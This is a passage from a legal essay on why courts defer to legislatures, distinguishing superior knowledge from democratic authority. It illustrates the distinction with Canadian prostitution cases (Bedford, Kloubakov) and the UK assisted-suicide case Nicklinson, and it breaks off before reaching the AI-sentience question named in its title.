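# Judicial deference on contested moral questions: superior knowledge, democratic authority and the case of AI sentience

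## Two reasons for a court to defer to a legislature

A court defers when it gives weight to the judgment of the branch of government whose action it is reviewing, usually the legislature or the executive. Deference matters most in cases about rights. Many democracies let judges test laws against a list of basic rights, such as life, liberty and respect for private life. Most of these rights allow for limits, so someone has to decide whether the reasons for a limit are good enough. Where citizens disagree morally, as they do about prostitution and assisted dying, unelected judges often hesitate to replace the legislature's answer with their own.

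Suppose a legislature bans a dangerous practice, and someone who wants to engage in it goes to court. The judges doubt that the country needs a total ban, because a permit system seems as if it would protect people just as well. The government's lawyer can give two reasons to defer. The first is that officials know more than the court, since they have watched the practice for years, and they expect permits to fail. The second is that the decision belongs to the legislature, because people disagree about how much danger a free society should tolerate and they elected a parliament to settle such questions. A judge may uphold the ban for either reason, and can accept one while rejecting the other.

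A court can also side with the government without deferring to it. It defers only when it gives weight to another body's judgment because that body made it, and not only because the reasons behind it are persuasive. Cora Chan's *Methods of Deference in Human Rights Adjudication* (2022) similarly describes deference as leeway that the court would not have granted if it had weighed only its own reasons on the rights issue.

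Two House of Lords cases that Chan compares in an earlier article, *Deference, expertise and information-gathering powers* (2013), show the difference between being persuaded by an expert's argument and deferring to the expert. In *Re E* (2008), the judges had to decide whether the police in Belfast had done enough to protect a child from loyalist violence on the way to school. The police showed that ordinary crowd tactics had backfired and that the surroundings made arrests by force difficult. The judges did not defer, because they found this argument from police experience convincing. In the Belmarsh case (2004), the government could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial only if Britain faced a public emergency threatening the life of the nation. Lord Bingham had misgivings about whether it did, and Lord Scott had "very great doubt". The majority accepted the government's assessment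 anyway, partly because they thought the executive was generally better at judging such threats. This was deference, because they relied on who had made the assessment to make up for weaknesses in the argument for it.

The Belmarsh majority relied, at least in part, on the epistemic ground for deference, which is that the other body is more likely to be right. Chan defends this ground by comparing it to how courts treat expert witnesses. When two experts disagree and a judge finds their arguments equally strong, the judge may consider their qualifications and experience, and few people would call that irrational. By the same reasoning, a judge may give weight to a government's better information. But Chan would require the government to prove that its information is better, and she cites the intelligence failure over Iraq as a reason not to presume it. A judge's uncertainty is also not enough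 to justify deference, since the legislature may be just as uncertain or know even less.

The democratic reason for deference is that the choice belongs to elected representatives, whether or not they are more likely to be right. Aileen Kavanagh (2023), in *Constitutionalism beyond Manicheanism*, sets out the best-known argument for it, by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Waldron argues that because citizens disagree about what rights require, respecting them means letting them take part as equals in settling the disagreement, through the legislature they elect. Ronald Dworkin disagreed, and thought it unfair to let the majority decide what rights people have against it. Waldron goes further than deference and concludes that courts should not override legislation about rights at all. A judge who defers for the democratic reason gives weight to parliament's vote but may still overrule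 it.

Judges seldom distinguish between the two grounds. They often use the phrase "institutional competence", which can mean knowledge, authority or both. In *Shvidler* (2025), a case about sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the UK Supreme Court credited ministers with "special constitutional responsibilities" and also with "superior institutional competence" to judge whether the sanctions were useful. The second phrase seems to mean knowledge there. Elsewhere in the judgment, in a passage that Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) quotes, the judges tied the respect they owed to "relative institutional expertise and democratic accountability", without separating the two. Six years earlier, in a challenge to the British cap on welfare benefits, the same court had treated the subject, socio-economic policy, as a reason to defer on both grounds.

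### How to tell which ground a judge is using

The two reasons for deference respond differently to new evidence. Suppose that the trial over the ban lasts for months, experts from countries with permit systems testify, the government's lawyers cross-examine them, and the court ends up with a better record than parliament ever had. The government can then no longer claim deference on the ground that it knows more, unless it can say what it still knows that the court does not. It can still argue that the decision belongs to parliament, because a member of parliament can accept every finding about permits abroad and think that the few remaining deaths are too many, or that the state should not license such a practice at all. Better evidence does affect this democratic ground indirectly. If the government defended the ban only by a prediction that turns out to be wrong, it has to find some other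 purpose that the ban serves.

The strength of the two grounds also depends on different things. The epistemic ground depends on expertise and track record, which count for more the closer they are to the exact question. Chan gives the example of a minister who bars a man from the country as a suspected terrorist and cannot show the court the intelligence. The minister may point out that the government gathers more information than judges do, which gives the court some reason to defer. A record of correctly judging which individuals were terrorists in earlier cases would give it a considerably stronger reason.

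The democratic ground depends on whether elected members made a deliberate choice. A recent statute that they debated and voted on has a strong claim to deference, while a minister's regulation or a rule that parliament has not examined for a century has a weaker one. When the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the British ban on voting by prisoners in *Hirst* (2005), it observed that members of the legislature had held no substantive debate on whether modern penal policy still justified the ban. A thorough debate can support either ground, because people who deliberate well are also more likely to be right. A judge tests the legislature's knowledge by checking whether members had sound evidence in front of them, and its authority by checking whether they voted on this very question.

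The two grounds also differ in who can claim deference. An unelected body, such as the Environment Agency, may have superior knowledge. In *King v Environment Agency* (2018), landowners objected to a strategy that used their land to protect other places from flooding. The High Court found no interference with their rights, but added that the agency's considerable expertise in any case made it better placed than the court to make the necessary judgments. The philosopher David Estlund (2015) calls the general problem "any expert": if the case for letting judges decide rests only on their knowledge, it cannot explain why someone who would decide better should not replace them. Likewise, a parliament that relies on the epistemic ground has to accept that a regulator, a royal commission or even the court itself may know more. None of them can match parliament's claim on the democratic ground,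 because none is elected.

A legislature can claim to know more than a court about moral questions as well as facts, so the epistemic and democratic grounds for deference do not divide neatly into facts and values. Chan mentions two ways a legislature might know more about a moral question. Some moral questions depend partly on what people feel, such as how badly a satire on Christianity would wound believers, and members of parliament may have a better sense of this than judges have. Some theorists, including Waldron, also think that large and varied assemblies reason better about morals than courts do, because legal procedure and precedent hinder them less. Chan leaves open whether this justifies deference and notes that courts do not commonly defer for such reasons. She also points out that a judge may be quite sure of her own moral view, and so have no epistemic reason to defer, but still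 think that the legislature has the better right to choose. So a government that asks for deference on a contested moral question should say whether it is claiming moral insight or democratic authority.

### Grounds, factors and modes

Chan distinguishes the grounds for deference from the factors that indicate them. A ground links deference to something valuable, such as a better chance of reaching the correct answer or greater respect for how the constitution allocates power. A factor is a sign that a ground may be present, though further facts can show otherwise. Chan counts expertise as a factor, along with polycentricity, the lawyers' term for a problem with many linked interests, where a change to one affects all the others. If a ministry employs excellent scientists but did not consult them before deciding, their expertise gives the court no ground to defer. If outside groups file submissions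 that explain a polycentric problem to the judges, the court may become as competent as the ministry to deal with it.

One factor can support several grounds for deference. The complexity of a problem suggests that the court may get the answer wrong, which is an epistemic worry. It also suggests that many people with a stake in the outcome are not in the courtroom, which is a worry about participation and democracy. This partly explains why judgments move between the two grounds, since a judge who calls an issue "complex" has not said which one the complexity supports.

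Chan lists three sets of grounds for deference. The first is the epistemic ground. The second, constitutional legitimacy, includes the democratic ground, the constitution's rules about who decides, and values such as participation and public accountability, which sometimes call for closer review. For example, she would have courts defer less where a law affects people whom majorities tend to neglect. The third set covers the remaining practical considerations. A court may hold back to keep related areas of law coherent, to avoid a backlash that would weaken its power to protect rights, or because parliament is already considering the matter, as some of the judges did in *Nicklinson*, the British assisted-suicide case of 2014. These reasons can look democratic because they also leave the matter with parliament, but they are about consequences and timing.

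In *Two Modes of Judicial Deference* (2017), the legal philosopher Dimitrios Kyritsis draws a different distinction, between epistemic and robust deference. In the epistemic mode, the judge treats the legislature's view as evidence and may revise her own, but the standard for a good decision stays the same. In the robust mode, deference changes what she ought to do without changing her deliberation about the law's content. She may conclude that the law protects a right less well than it should and still give effect to it for reasons of institutional design. The two modes can also combine.

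These modes often match the two grounds. A judge who thinks the legislature better informed will naturally treat its view as evidence, and one who thinks the choice belongs to parliament will naturally uphold a law she considers mistaken. But Kyritsis (2020), in *Justifying constitutional review in the legitimacy register*, says explicitly that the modes concern how an official defers and not why. The reasons of institutional design behind robust deference include democracy, but also efficiency and the need for a stable division of power. The legal theorist Alon Harel (2019), in *Why legislatures owe deference to the courts*, even used the distinction to describe what legislatures owe to judges, which no argument from elections could support. So when a judge upholds a law that she thinks wrong, whether her ground is democratic depends on the reason she gives.

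### Facts and values in the proportionality test

Most of the courts in this debate use a four-stage proportionality test to judge limits on rights. A law that limits a right must pursue an important enough aim, be rationally connected to that aim, limit the right no more than the aim requires (which lawyers call necessity), and strike a fair balance between the individual's right and the public interest. German lawyers call the last three stages suitability, necessity and balance.

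Chan uses the facts of *Quila* (2011) to show where uncertainty can arise. The British government had raised the minimum age for a marriage visa from 18 to 21 to prevent forced marriages. The change also kept apart young couples who had married freely.

| Stage | Facts in issue | Values in issue |
|---|---|---|
| Important aim | How common forced marriage is | Whether preventing it matters enough to limit a right |
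| Rational connection | Whether a higher visa age can deter it | None |
| Necessity | Whether a milder rule would deter it to the same extent | None |
| Fair balance | How many forced marriages the rule deters, and how many free ones it obstructs | Whether the gain is worth the loss |

On this account, facts matter at every stage, and values matter at the first and last. The epistemic ground is therefore most obviously useful at the two middle stages, and the democratic ground at the first and last. The government lost in *Quila*. Lord Wilson considered the rule a sledgehammer and complained that the minister had not tried to find out the size of the nut. A government that asks a court to defer to its knowledge has a weak case if it has not investigated the facts.

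The necessity stage is less purely factual than it looks in the table. It is purely factual only when the question is whether a milder rule would work equally well. In practice, a milder rule often works nearly as well, and someone must then decide how much extra risk to accept for the sake of the right. A court can leave that decision to the final stage, where it is plainly a value judgment, or make it quietly at the necessity stage, where it looks like a question of evidence. This problem arises in arguments about safeguards for assisted dying.

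Judges sometimes defer at stages where deference fits less well. Zybutz (2025) reports that in *Shvidler* the Supreme Court insisted that a court must assess proportionality for itself, but allowed the ministers a wide margin at each of the four stages. Courts can also defer in ways other than giving weight to someone's views. Chan's examples include a more lenient standard of review, a lighter burden of proof for the government and a milder remedy. In the benefit-cap case, the majority asked only whether the policy was "manifestly without reasonable foundation", and Lord Wilson suggested that the same considerations might also count against a remedy if the claimants won. Chan asks whether a court that defers on both the standard of review and the remedy has counted one reason twice.

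### What a court can do with a law that fails the test

In the United Kingdom, the Human Rights Act 1998 gives domestic effect to most of the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. Section 3 requires courts to read legislation compatibly with those rights "so far as it is possible" to do so. If no such reading is possible, section 4 allows the higher courts to make a declaration of incompatibility, a formal statement that the statute breaches a Convention right. The statute stays in force, even against the person who won the case, and Parliament decides what to do. In the Belmarsh litigation, the House of Lords accepted that there was an emergency but held that detaining only foreign suspects was disproportionate and discriminatory, and declared the statute incompatible with the Convention. The declaration did not release the detainees, and Parliament replaced the scheme with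 control orders in 2005.

Under section 4 a court "may" make a declaration, so judges can find a breach and still decline to make one. They can also prefer a declaration to a bolder reading under section 3. The Lords did so in *Bellinger* (2003), where a transgender woman wanted the law to recognise her marriage. They could have tried to read "female" in the marriage statute to include her, but thought Parliament should reform the related areas of law together, which it soon did. Chan compares this with a similar case in Hong Kong, where the Court of Final Appeal suspended its order for twelve months to give the legislature time, but the legislature passed nothing. Deferring to a legislature on the remedy makes sense only where the legislature is likely to act.

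Kyritsis uses the term "weak constitutional review" for systems in which courts can declare a statute incompatible with rights but cannot invalidate it. He sees no contradiction in such systems, because a legislature can have a duty to respect rights even if no other body has the power to enforce it. But weak review does change the democratic case for deference. If Parliament keeps the final choice whatever the judges declare, the argument that judges must not make a declaration, to protect that choice, needs further support. The judges in *Nicklinson* divided over whether it had any.

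People who lose in the British courts can take their case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the Convention to all its member states. That court allows each state a margin of appreciation, which is some room to decide how to apply a Convention right. In *Handyside* (1976), about a British prosecution over a sex-education book for children, the court reasoned that European countries had no uniform conception of morals, and that national authorities were better placed to judge what morals required in their own societies because they were in close contact with them. The margin tends to be wider where European states disagree, and narrower where most of them agree or where an especially important aspect of a person's life is at stake.

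The margin of appreciation that the Strasbourg court allows a state resembles domestic deference, and superior knowledge and democratic authority can both support it. But an international court that allows this margin leaves room to the state as a whole, without choosing between its parliament and its judges. When Strasbourg holds that a matter falls within the British margin, British institutions still have to work out which of them should decide it, so a British judge who only points to the margin has not yet given a reason to defer to Parliament. This mistake is easy to make because the same term has been used for domestic deference. In *Shvidler*, a British court allowed a "margin of appreciation" to British ministers.

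Canadian courts have stronger powers. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms is part of the constitution, and a law that breaches it has no force to the extent of the breach. Judges can suspend a ruling that a law is invalid to give the legislature time to replace it. Section 7 of the Charter protects life, liberty and security of the person, and allows the state to take them away only in accordance with "the principles of fundamental justice". The Supreme Court of Canada has drawn three requirements from that phrase. A law must not be arbitrary, which means that its effects on the claimant's rights must be connected to its purpose. It must not be overbroad, which means that it must not cover conduct unrelated to that purpose. And its effects must not be grossly disproportionate to that purpose.

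If a claimant proves a breach of section 7, the government can still defend the law under section 1 of the Charter, which permits reasonable limits on rights if they can be "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". The government carries the burden, and the four-stage test applies. Legislatures can also expressly declare under section 33 that a law shall operate despite section 7 and certain other rights, for renewable periods of up to five years. Elected members can therefore sometimes prevail even under strong review, provided they are willing to override the right openly. The claimants in *Bedford* (2013), on prostitution, and *Carter* (2015), on assisted dying, relied on section 7, so they first had to show what the law did to people, which made the evidence at trial unusually important.

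## Bedford: Canadian prostitution laws and findings of fact at trial

When Terri Jean Bedford, Amy Lebovitch and Valerie Scott brought their case, selling sex was legal in Canada but most ways of organising the work were not. They challenged three Criminal Code offences. The first was keeping or using a "common bawdy-house", which meant any place used for prostitution, including the home of a woman who worked alone. The second was living on the avails of prostitution, which carried up to ten years in prison. Courts had read it to cover anyone who supplied a service to a sex worker because of her trade, such as a driver or a bodyguard. The third was communicating in public for the purpose of prostitution. Sex workers could therefore legally sell sex only on the street, where it was a crime to discuss the deal, or by "out-calls" to a client's home or hotel.

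All three women had worked on the street and indoors and found indoor work safer. Bedford had served fifteen months in jail for bawdy-house offences. Lebovitch worked from home, where she checked clients' names with directory assistance and phoned someone when each client arrived, but fear of prosecution had sometimes sent her back to the street. Scott led an organisation of sex workers and wanted to open an indoor business with a bodyguard. As McIvor (2020) points out in *Social Science Evidence in Poverty-Related Charter Claims*, all three had more control over their work by then than many women on the street have. The court therefore also needed evidence about other people.

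In *Canada (Attorney General) v. Bedford* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada put the trial record at more than 25,000 pages in 88 volumes. It included sworn statements, academic studies, reports of expert panels, newspaper articles and parliamentary debates, and lawyers cross-examined some of the witnesses. The claimants' main expert was John Lowman, a professor who had studied prostitution in Vancouver for thirty years. The government argued that sex work is dangerous however people do it, and relied chiefly on Melissa Farley, a psychologist who had founded a research organisation on prostitution.

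Justice Susan Himel of the Ontario Superior Court ruled for the three women on 28 September 2010. She found that each offence made sex work more dangerous. The safest way to sell sex was to work independently from a fixed indoor place, and the bawdy-house offence made that a crime. The avails offence stopped sex workers from hiring drivers and guards, so they had to work alone or with people willing to break the law. It also made them more dependent on pimps. The communicating offence affected street workers, who already faced the most violence. They needed to talk to a client before getting into his car, to judge whether he was drunk or dangerous, and Himel called this screening an "essential tool". The offence had also driven them from familiar streets, where friends and regular customers might look out for them, to isolated ones.

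The ruling caused a political row. York University's *Bedford v Canada* (2010) quotes a Conservative member of parliament, Joy Smith, who said the nation was taking on the role of a "pimp". In court, the governments of Canada and Ontario argued that the danger came from violent clients and the women's own choice of work, not from the law. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected this argument because poverty, addiction or a pimp's threats left many street workers with little real choice, and the work was in any case legal. The Court compared the offences to a law against wearing a bicycle helmet, which would make riding more dangerous even though the cyclist chooses to ride.

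### Who decides what the studies show

Most of Himel's important findings concerned social and legislative facts, which are general facts about society that a law's justification depends on, such as whether indoor work is safer than street work. Adjudicative facts are about the case at hand, such as whether a certain client attacked a certain woman. Canadian appeal courts normally accept a trial judge's adjudicative findings unless the judge made a "palpable and overriding error", which is a clear mistake that affected the result.

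In *Bedford v. Can. (A.G.)* (2012), the Ontario Court of Appeal agreed with Himel that the bawdy-house and avails offences were unconstitutional as they stood, but upheld the communicating offence by three to two. The court decided that it owed her deference on whether witnesses were credible and experts objective, but none on social and legislative facts. The majority could therefore reconsider the value of screening clients. They thought that Himel had relied on "anecdotal evidence" and her own common sense. They reasoned that a client might seem harmless and turn violent later, and that a desperate woman might go with a man who frightened her.

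A respectable argument supports their approach. Watching a witness gives a trial judge an advantage over appeal judges, but appeal judges can read a statistical study just as well. The Supreme Court had itself suggested in 1995, in a case about tobacco advertising, that appeal courts owe less deference to findings of legislative fact.

Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court of Canada, held that the usual standard applies to social and legislative facts too. Her first reason was that, without deference, a new panel would have to spend hours or weeks on evidence that the trial judge had already worked through. She also thought it impossible to separate the kinds of finding. Himel had based her conclusions about safety on the claimants' accounts, the experts' testimony and the published studies together, so an appeal court could not defer to her about the witnesses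 and start afresh on the rest. Practice had also changed since 1995. Courts now preferred to receive social science through expert witnesses, and an Ontario inquiry into flawed forensic evidence had stressed the trial judge's role in guarding against bad experts. McLachlin rejected the argument about reading studies because it would equally weaken deference on adjudicative facts whenever the evidence was in writing, which no one accepted.

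The Court then restored Himel's ruling on communicating. Both sex workers and experts had supported her finding about screening clients, and the appeal majority had overlooked that the law pushed sex workers onto isolated streets. The Court applied the same rule to the evidence on assisted dying in *Carter*.

This is deference, because appeal judges must accept findings they might not have made themselves, but they defer to the trial judge rather than to Parliament. Himel was unelected and had no authority to choose a prostitution policy for Canadians. The main reason for accepting her findings was epistemic, since she had studied the evidence closely. Repeating her work would also be expensive. Neither reason depends on democratic authority.

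The rule also weakens any claim that Parliament knows better than the courts. A government that loses on the facts at trial has to show a clear error, and cannot simply ask the appeal court to prefer Parliament's opinion. The other side can also use Parliament's own inquiries as evidence. Himel's finding about isolated streets, for example, drew on a 2006 report by a House of Commons subcommittee.

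New evidence does not always reopen a settled question. In 1990 the Supreme Court upheld the bawdy-house and communicating offences in an advisory opinion. In *Bedford* it held that a trial judge may revisit such a ruling if a new legal issue arises, or if the circumstances or evidence change enough to alter the whole debate. Himel could consider security of the person because the 1990 majority had dealt only with physical liberty. She could not reconsider whether the communicating offence was a justified limit on free expression, because the Court had already decided that point, and more recent studies and changed attitudes were not enough to reopen it.

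### Arbitrariness, overbreadth and gross disproportionality

Himel found that the offences reduced sex workers' security. To win under section 7 of the Charter, the claimants also had to show that each offence was arbitrary, overbroad or grossly disproportionate.

*Chaoulli* (2005) provides an example of arbitrariness. To protect its public health system, Quebec had banned private insurance for services that the system covered. The Supreme Court's majority looked at evidence from other countries and found that public and private cover could coexist. Three of the four majority judges called the ban arbitrary because it had no real connection with its aim.

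A law is overbroad when it is arbitrary in part, meaning that it makes sense for some of the people it affects but not for others. In *Heywood* (1994), a law meant to protect children barred certain offenders from loitering in public parks. It applied even to offenders who were no danger to children, and to parks where children were unlikely to go.

A grossly disproportionate law serves its aim but does extreme harm to the claimant. The Court's example is a law that imposes a life sentence for spitting on the pavement to keep the streets clean.

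In all three tests, the judge takes the law's aim at face value and compares it with the law's effect on the claimant. She does not ask how well the law works or how many people benefit, and it is enough that the law fails a test in its effect on one person. She considers benefits to society only under section 1.

The result therefore depends heavily on how the court describes the aim. The governments argued that the bawdy-house offence, alone and together with the others, was meant to deter prostitution, and that the avails offence was meant to fight its commercialisation and promote dignity and equality. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, relying on legislative history and earlier cases. Judges had long traced the bawdy-house offence to the harm that disorderly houses did to their neighbours. In the 1990 opinion, Chief Justice Brian Dickson had read the communicating offence as aimed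 at street nuisance and declined to adopt a colleague's view that it also addressed the exploitation of women. The Court added that a government cannot give an old law a new purpose to defend it.

| Offence | Aim, according to the Supreme Court | Trial judge, 2010 | Court of Appeal, 2012 | Supreme Court, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bawdy-house | Prevent neighbourhood disorder; protect public health and safety | Overbroad, grossly disproportionate | Overbroad, grossly disproportionate | Grossly disproportionate |
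| Living on the avails | Stop pimps from exploiting sex workers | Arbitrary, overbroad, grossly disproportionate | Overbroad, grossly disproportionate | Overbroad |
| Communicating | Keep the nuisance of street prostitution out of public view | Grossly disproportionate | Upheld | Grossly disproportionate |

Two of the offences aimed to prevent nuisance, so the Court had to weigh noise, congestion and harassment against assault and murder, which it could do without deciding whether prostitution is wrong. Someone who thinks prostitution deeply immoral can still agree that preventing nuisance does not justify endangering women's lives, especially when Himel had found that neighbours rarely complained about indoor prostitution. The Court mentioned Grandma's House, a Vancouver refuge where street workers could take clients. It closed after prosecutors brought bawdy-house charges, at a time when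 people feared, correctly, that a serial killer, later identified as Robert Pickton, was at work in the area. The avails offence was even easier to judge without taking a moral position, because the Court could test it against its own aim of protecting sex workers from exploitation, which gave no reason to punish someone such as a sex worker's accountant.

The reasoning involved value judgments. A judge who calls an effect "grossly" disproportionate is weighing it against the law's aim, even if nearly everyone would weigh them the same way. Lucky (2013), in a thesis on the role of expertise in *Bedford*, argues that presenting law as neutral and objective hides the values in Canadian rights cases. This criticism applies best to how the Court identified the aim of the offences. If the Court had accepted that they existed to discourage prostitution for the sake of women's equality, the same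 findings about danger would have raised a much harder moral question.

### Can one judge find social facts reliably?

The Supreme Court's rule gives great weight to one judge's reading of social science, a field in which judges are seldom trained. Lowman (2016), in an account of his own testimony, recalls the classic legal test for expert evidence, which is that ordinary people would be unlikely to judge the matter correctly without help. A judge who needs that help still has to decide which expert is right. She also depends on the evidence the parties present, and McIvor notes that each side in *Bedford* tried to discredit the other's experts. The Court of Appeal acknowledged that nearly all the studies dealt with street prostitution, which made the comparison with indoor work less certain. Waltman (2014), a political scientist who studies legal challenges to prostitution as a violation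 of equality, reassesses the evidence at length and criticizes the decisions.

Deference on appeal makes any mistake harder to correct. Two judges in different provinces could read the same studies in opposite ways without either making an error clear enough for an appeal court to intervene. Scholars McIvor discusses share some of these worries. Before the Supreme Court ruled in *Bedford*, Julia Hughes and Vanessa MacDonnell compared Canadian and German courts and found the Canadian treatment of social science inconsistent. Jodi Lazare strongly criticized a court's use of social science in a polygamy case, though she later praised the trial judge in *Carter*. Michelle Bloodworth thinks judges are uncomfortable with social science but could handle it with proper guidance.

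The best reply is to compare the judge with Parliament, which had not done well on this subject. The Fraser Report, produced by a special committee in 1985, drew on extensive research, but Parliament largely ignored its recommendations and introduced the communicating offence that year. McIvor is reluctant to blame the legislators, because a law's effects may not be known until it is in force. But that is a reason to value a later trial, in which Himel could examine 25 years of experience with the offence. Parliament can investigate its own laws, as the 2006 subcommittee did, but it doesn't have to act on what it learns. A trial judge has to hear both sides and explain in writing which evidence she accepts.

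Section 7 also requires less of Himel than the critics suggest. In the Supreme Court of Canada's view, it was enough if screening could have kept one woman out of Pickton's car, so Himel did not need to estimate how many assaults the offences caused across Canada. This reply is weaker under section 1, where a judge has to weigh the benefits for society as a whole. *Bedford* shows little about how well courts do that, because the governments hardly argued the point in the Supreme Court.

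### The room left for Parliament

The governments had asked the courts to defer to Parliament on how to deal with the problems of prostitution. The Supreme Court of Canada answered that deference had no part in deciding whether a law endangered people, and could matter only at the next stage, under the principles of fundamental justice. The tests at that stage allow a legislature some leeway, since only an extreme mismatch between a law's harm and its aim counts as gross disproportionality. The Ontario Court of Appeal had warned judges not to find a law overbroad merely because they would have chosen different means. But the Supreme Court did not treat Parliament's opinion as a reason to doubt Himel's findings or to tolerate the danger.

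Under section 1, the governments argued that the avails offence had to be broad because pimps can pose as drivers and the women they have intimidated rarely testify. The Court accepted that such practical enforcement concerns could justify an overbroad law, but it rejected this argument because the offence also applied to receptionists and accountants who were clearly not exploiting anyone.

The Court deferred to Parliament most in its choice of remedy. It suspended its ruling for a year, though it admitted that sex workers would meanwhile face risks that violated their rights. It thought that a sudden end to regulation would worry many Canadians. It also noted that the offences affected one another, so allowing security staff might affect whether a rule against bawdy-house nuisance was constitutional. It called the whole subject "a complex and delicate matter" and left Parliament free to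 limit where and how people sold sex, as long as it respected their rights. Complexity could be an epistemic reason to defer, but the Court did not suggest that Parliament understood the dangers better than Himel, and it kept the finding that the old policy put lives at risk.

### The 2014 Act and *Kloubakov*

Parliament used the year to pass a law with a different aim. Stephen Harper's Conservative government introduced the Protection of Communities and Exploited Persons Act, which took effect in late 2014. In its preamble, Parliament describes exploitation as inherent in prostitution, objects to treating sexual activity as a commodity, and states its aim of discouraging prostitution to protect dignity and equality. The governments had failed to persuade the Supreme Court that the old offences had such an aim, but elected members had now voted for it. As Canadian Lawyer reports in *Aspects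 of law that made purchasing sex a crime do not violate sex workers' rights*, the Act made it a crime to buy sex but not to sell it. It also created new offences of procuring and of receiving a material benefit from another person's sex work.

In 2018, Mikhail Kloubakov and Hicham Moustaine were paid drivers for an escort business in Alberta. The Act exempts some people from the material-benefit offence, including those who provide a service at a fair price, but not when the benefit comes from a commercial enterprise that sells sex. According to Medicine Hat News' *Supreme Court of Canada dismisses constitutional challenge of sex-work law* (2025), the trial judge found the new offences too broad because they could apply to people who helped keep sex workers safe. The Alberta Court of Appeal disagreed, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld both offences in July 2025. York University's *R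 v Kloubakov* (2025) concludes that such offences can survive a constitutional challenge if Parliament drafts them carefully to target exploitation.

A legislature can make some facts matter less by declaring a moral aim, though it may not avoid factual review altogether. Punishing an honest bodyguard has nothing to do with stopping exploitation, but if the law aims to end the sex trade, punishing him may serve that aim by making the trade harder to carry on. It is then much harder to claim that the law is arbitrary or overbroad. The ban on buying sex also weakens another part of the argument in *Bedford*, which relied on the women doing something legal.

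But a new aim does not make sex work any safer. Courts still have to find out what a law does to people, and *Bedford* allows no deference on that question. They must also still consider gross disproportionality, and a moral aim changes that analysis because the judge now has to compare danger to life with a goal such as equality or dignity, whose importance citizens dispute. The democratic ground for deference is strongest on that comparison, and better evidence about danger cannot settle it. If the case reaches section 1, courts face another factual question, whether the law reduces prostitution, which researchers can at least try to measure. Parliament could avoid that question only by defending the law purely as condemnation and giving up the claim that it protects anyone.

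Parliament maintained that claim in 2014. infonews.ca's *Supreme Court of Canada dismisses constitutional challenge of sex-work law* describes the Act as intended to protect sex workers from people who commercialise the trade and to let them shield themselves from dangerous clients. The question in *Kloubakov* was therefore close to the one in *Bedford*. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2025) summarises it as whether the offences were too broad and stopped sex workers from protecting themselves. So the ruling is weak evidence that a moral aim defeats factual review. The two offences targeted exploitation, an aim the Court had already accepted for the old avails offence, and the ban on buying sex was not under challenge.

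The case also lacked claimants like Bedford, Lebovitch and Scott. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Federal regime governing sex work* notes that the appellants were not sex workers. The Women's Legal Education and Action Fund's *Supreme Court's decision in Kloubakov fails to consider lived realities* (2025) criticised the Court for overlooking what sex workers experience. A challenge by sex workers to the ban on buying sex, with a trial record like Himel's, would more directly test how far Parliament's moral aim can protect a law that endangers people.

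## Nicklinson: assisted suicide in the UK Supreme Court

Tony Nicklinson was 51 when a stroke left him unable to move anything except his head and eyes. He communicated by blinking to pick out letters, and for about seven years he wanted to die. He wanted a doctor to give him a lethal injection. If that was not possible, he was willing to use a machine, invented by the Australian doctor Philip Nitschke, that would release a drug when Nicklinson blinked a pass phrase into a computer. The High Court ruled against him in 2012. He stopped eating, and died of pneumonia that August.

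His widow, Jane Nicklinson, appealed, and Paul Lamb joined the case. A car crash in 1990 had left Lamb able to move only his right hand, and he was in pain every day. Nobody questioned either man's mental capacity. Neither man's condition was likely to kill him soon, which mattered because most proposals to change the law covered only the terminally ill.

The Suicide Act 1961 abolished the crime of suicide in England and Wales, as the UK Supreme Court explains in *R (on the application of Nicklinson and another) v Ministry of Justice* (2014). Section 2 of the Act made it an offence to encourage or assist another person's suicide, with a maximum sentence of fourteen years. A prosecution requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the prosecution service. Parliament re-enacted the offence in clearer words in 2009.

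Prosecutors rarely charge anyone with assisting suicide. Under the Director's 2010 policy, they tend not to charge a close relative or friend who acts purely out of compassion. Between 1998 and 2011, 215 people from the United Kingdom ended their lives with the help of Dignitas, a Swiss organisation, and prosecutors charged none of those who helped them get to Switzerland. A third man, known as Martin, wanted the Director to make the policy clearer for professional carers. All nine judges rejected his claim, on grounds that have little to do with deference to Parliament.

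Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. In *Pretty* (2002), a British woman with motor neurone disease wanted her husband's help to die. The Strasbourg court held that section 2 interfered with her private life but that the United Kingdom could justify the interference, because states were primarily responsible for assessing the risk of abuse. Lamb and Jane Nicklinson accepted that section 2 had an important aim, protecting vulnerable people from pressure to die, and that the ban was rationally connected to that aim. They argued that the ban failed the last two stages of the proportionality test, necessity and fair balance, when applied to someone who had firmly and freely decided to die but could not act without help.

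### How the nine justices divided

The court ruled on 25 June 2014, after six months of deliberation that Lord Wilson called more intense than any he had known. All nine judges wrote judgments, and the court dismissed the appeal by seven to two. The judges agreed that Strasbourg had left the question to the United Kingdom, and that the Human Rights Act gave them jurisdiction to consider it. They disagreed about whether a court should ever use that jurisdiction against this law.

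| Justices | Should a court be willing to rule that the ban breaches Article 8? | Declaration of incompatibility in 2014? |
|---|---|---|
| Lady Hale, Lord Kerr | Yes | Yes |
| Lords Neuberger, Mance and Wilson | Yes, on proper evidence and once Parliament has had a chance to act | No |
| Lord Clarke | Yes if Parliament declines to debate the matter, otherwise only in exceptional circumstances | No |
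| Lord Reed | Not at present, because Parliament's assessment deserves very considerable weight | No |
| Lords Sumption and Hughes | No, the decision is for Parliament | No |

In its summary, the UK Supreme Court describes the last four judges as holding that Parliament is "inherently better qualified" to assess the issues. That phrase is as ambiguous as "institutional competence", so one has to look at each judge's reasons.

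### Lord Neuberger: moral questions and reasons to wait

The government argued that such a controversial moral issue belonged to Parliament. Lord Neuberger, the president of the UK Supreme Court, did not think the court should refuse to consider the case for that reason. Judges had been making moral choices about life and death for decades. In *Bland* (1993), the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, let doctors stop treating a man in a persistent vegetative state. Judges later allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing the operation would kill one of them. In 2002 a High Court judge upheld the right of a paralysed woman, Ms B, to have her ventilator turned off. Judges had asked Parliament to legislate on such questions, but it had been content to leave them to the courts.

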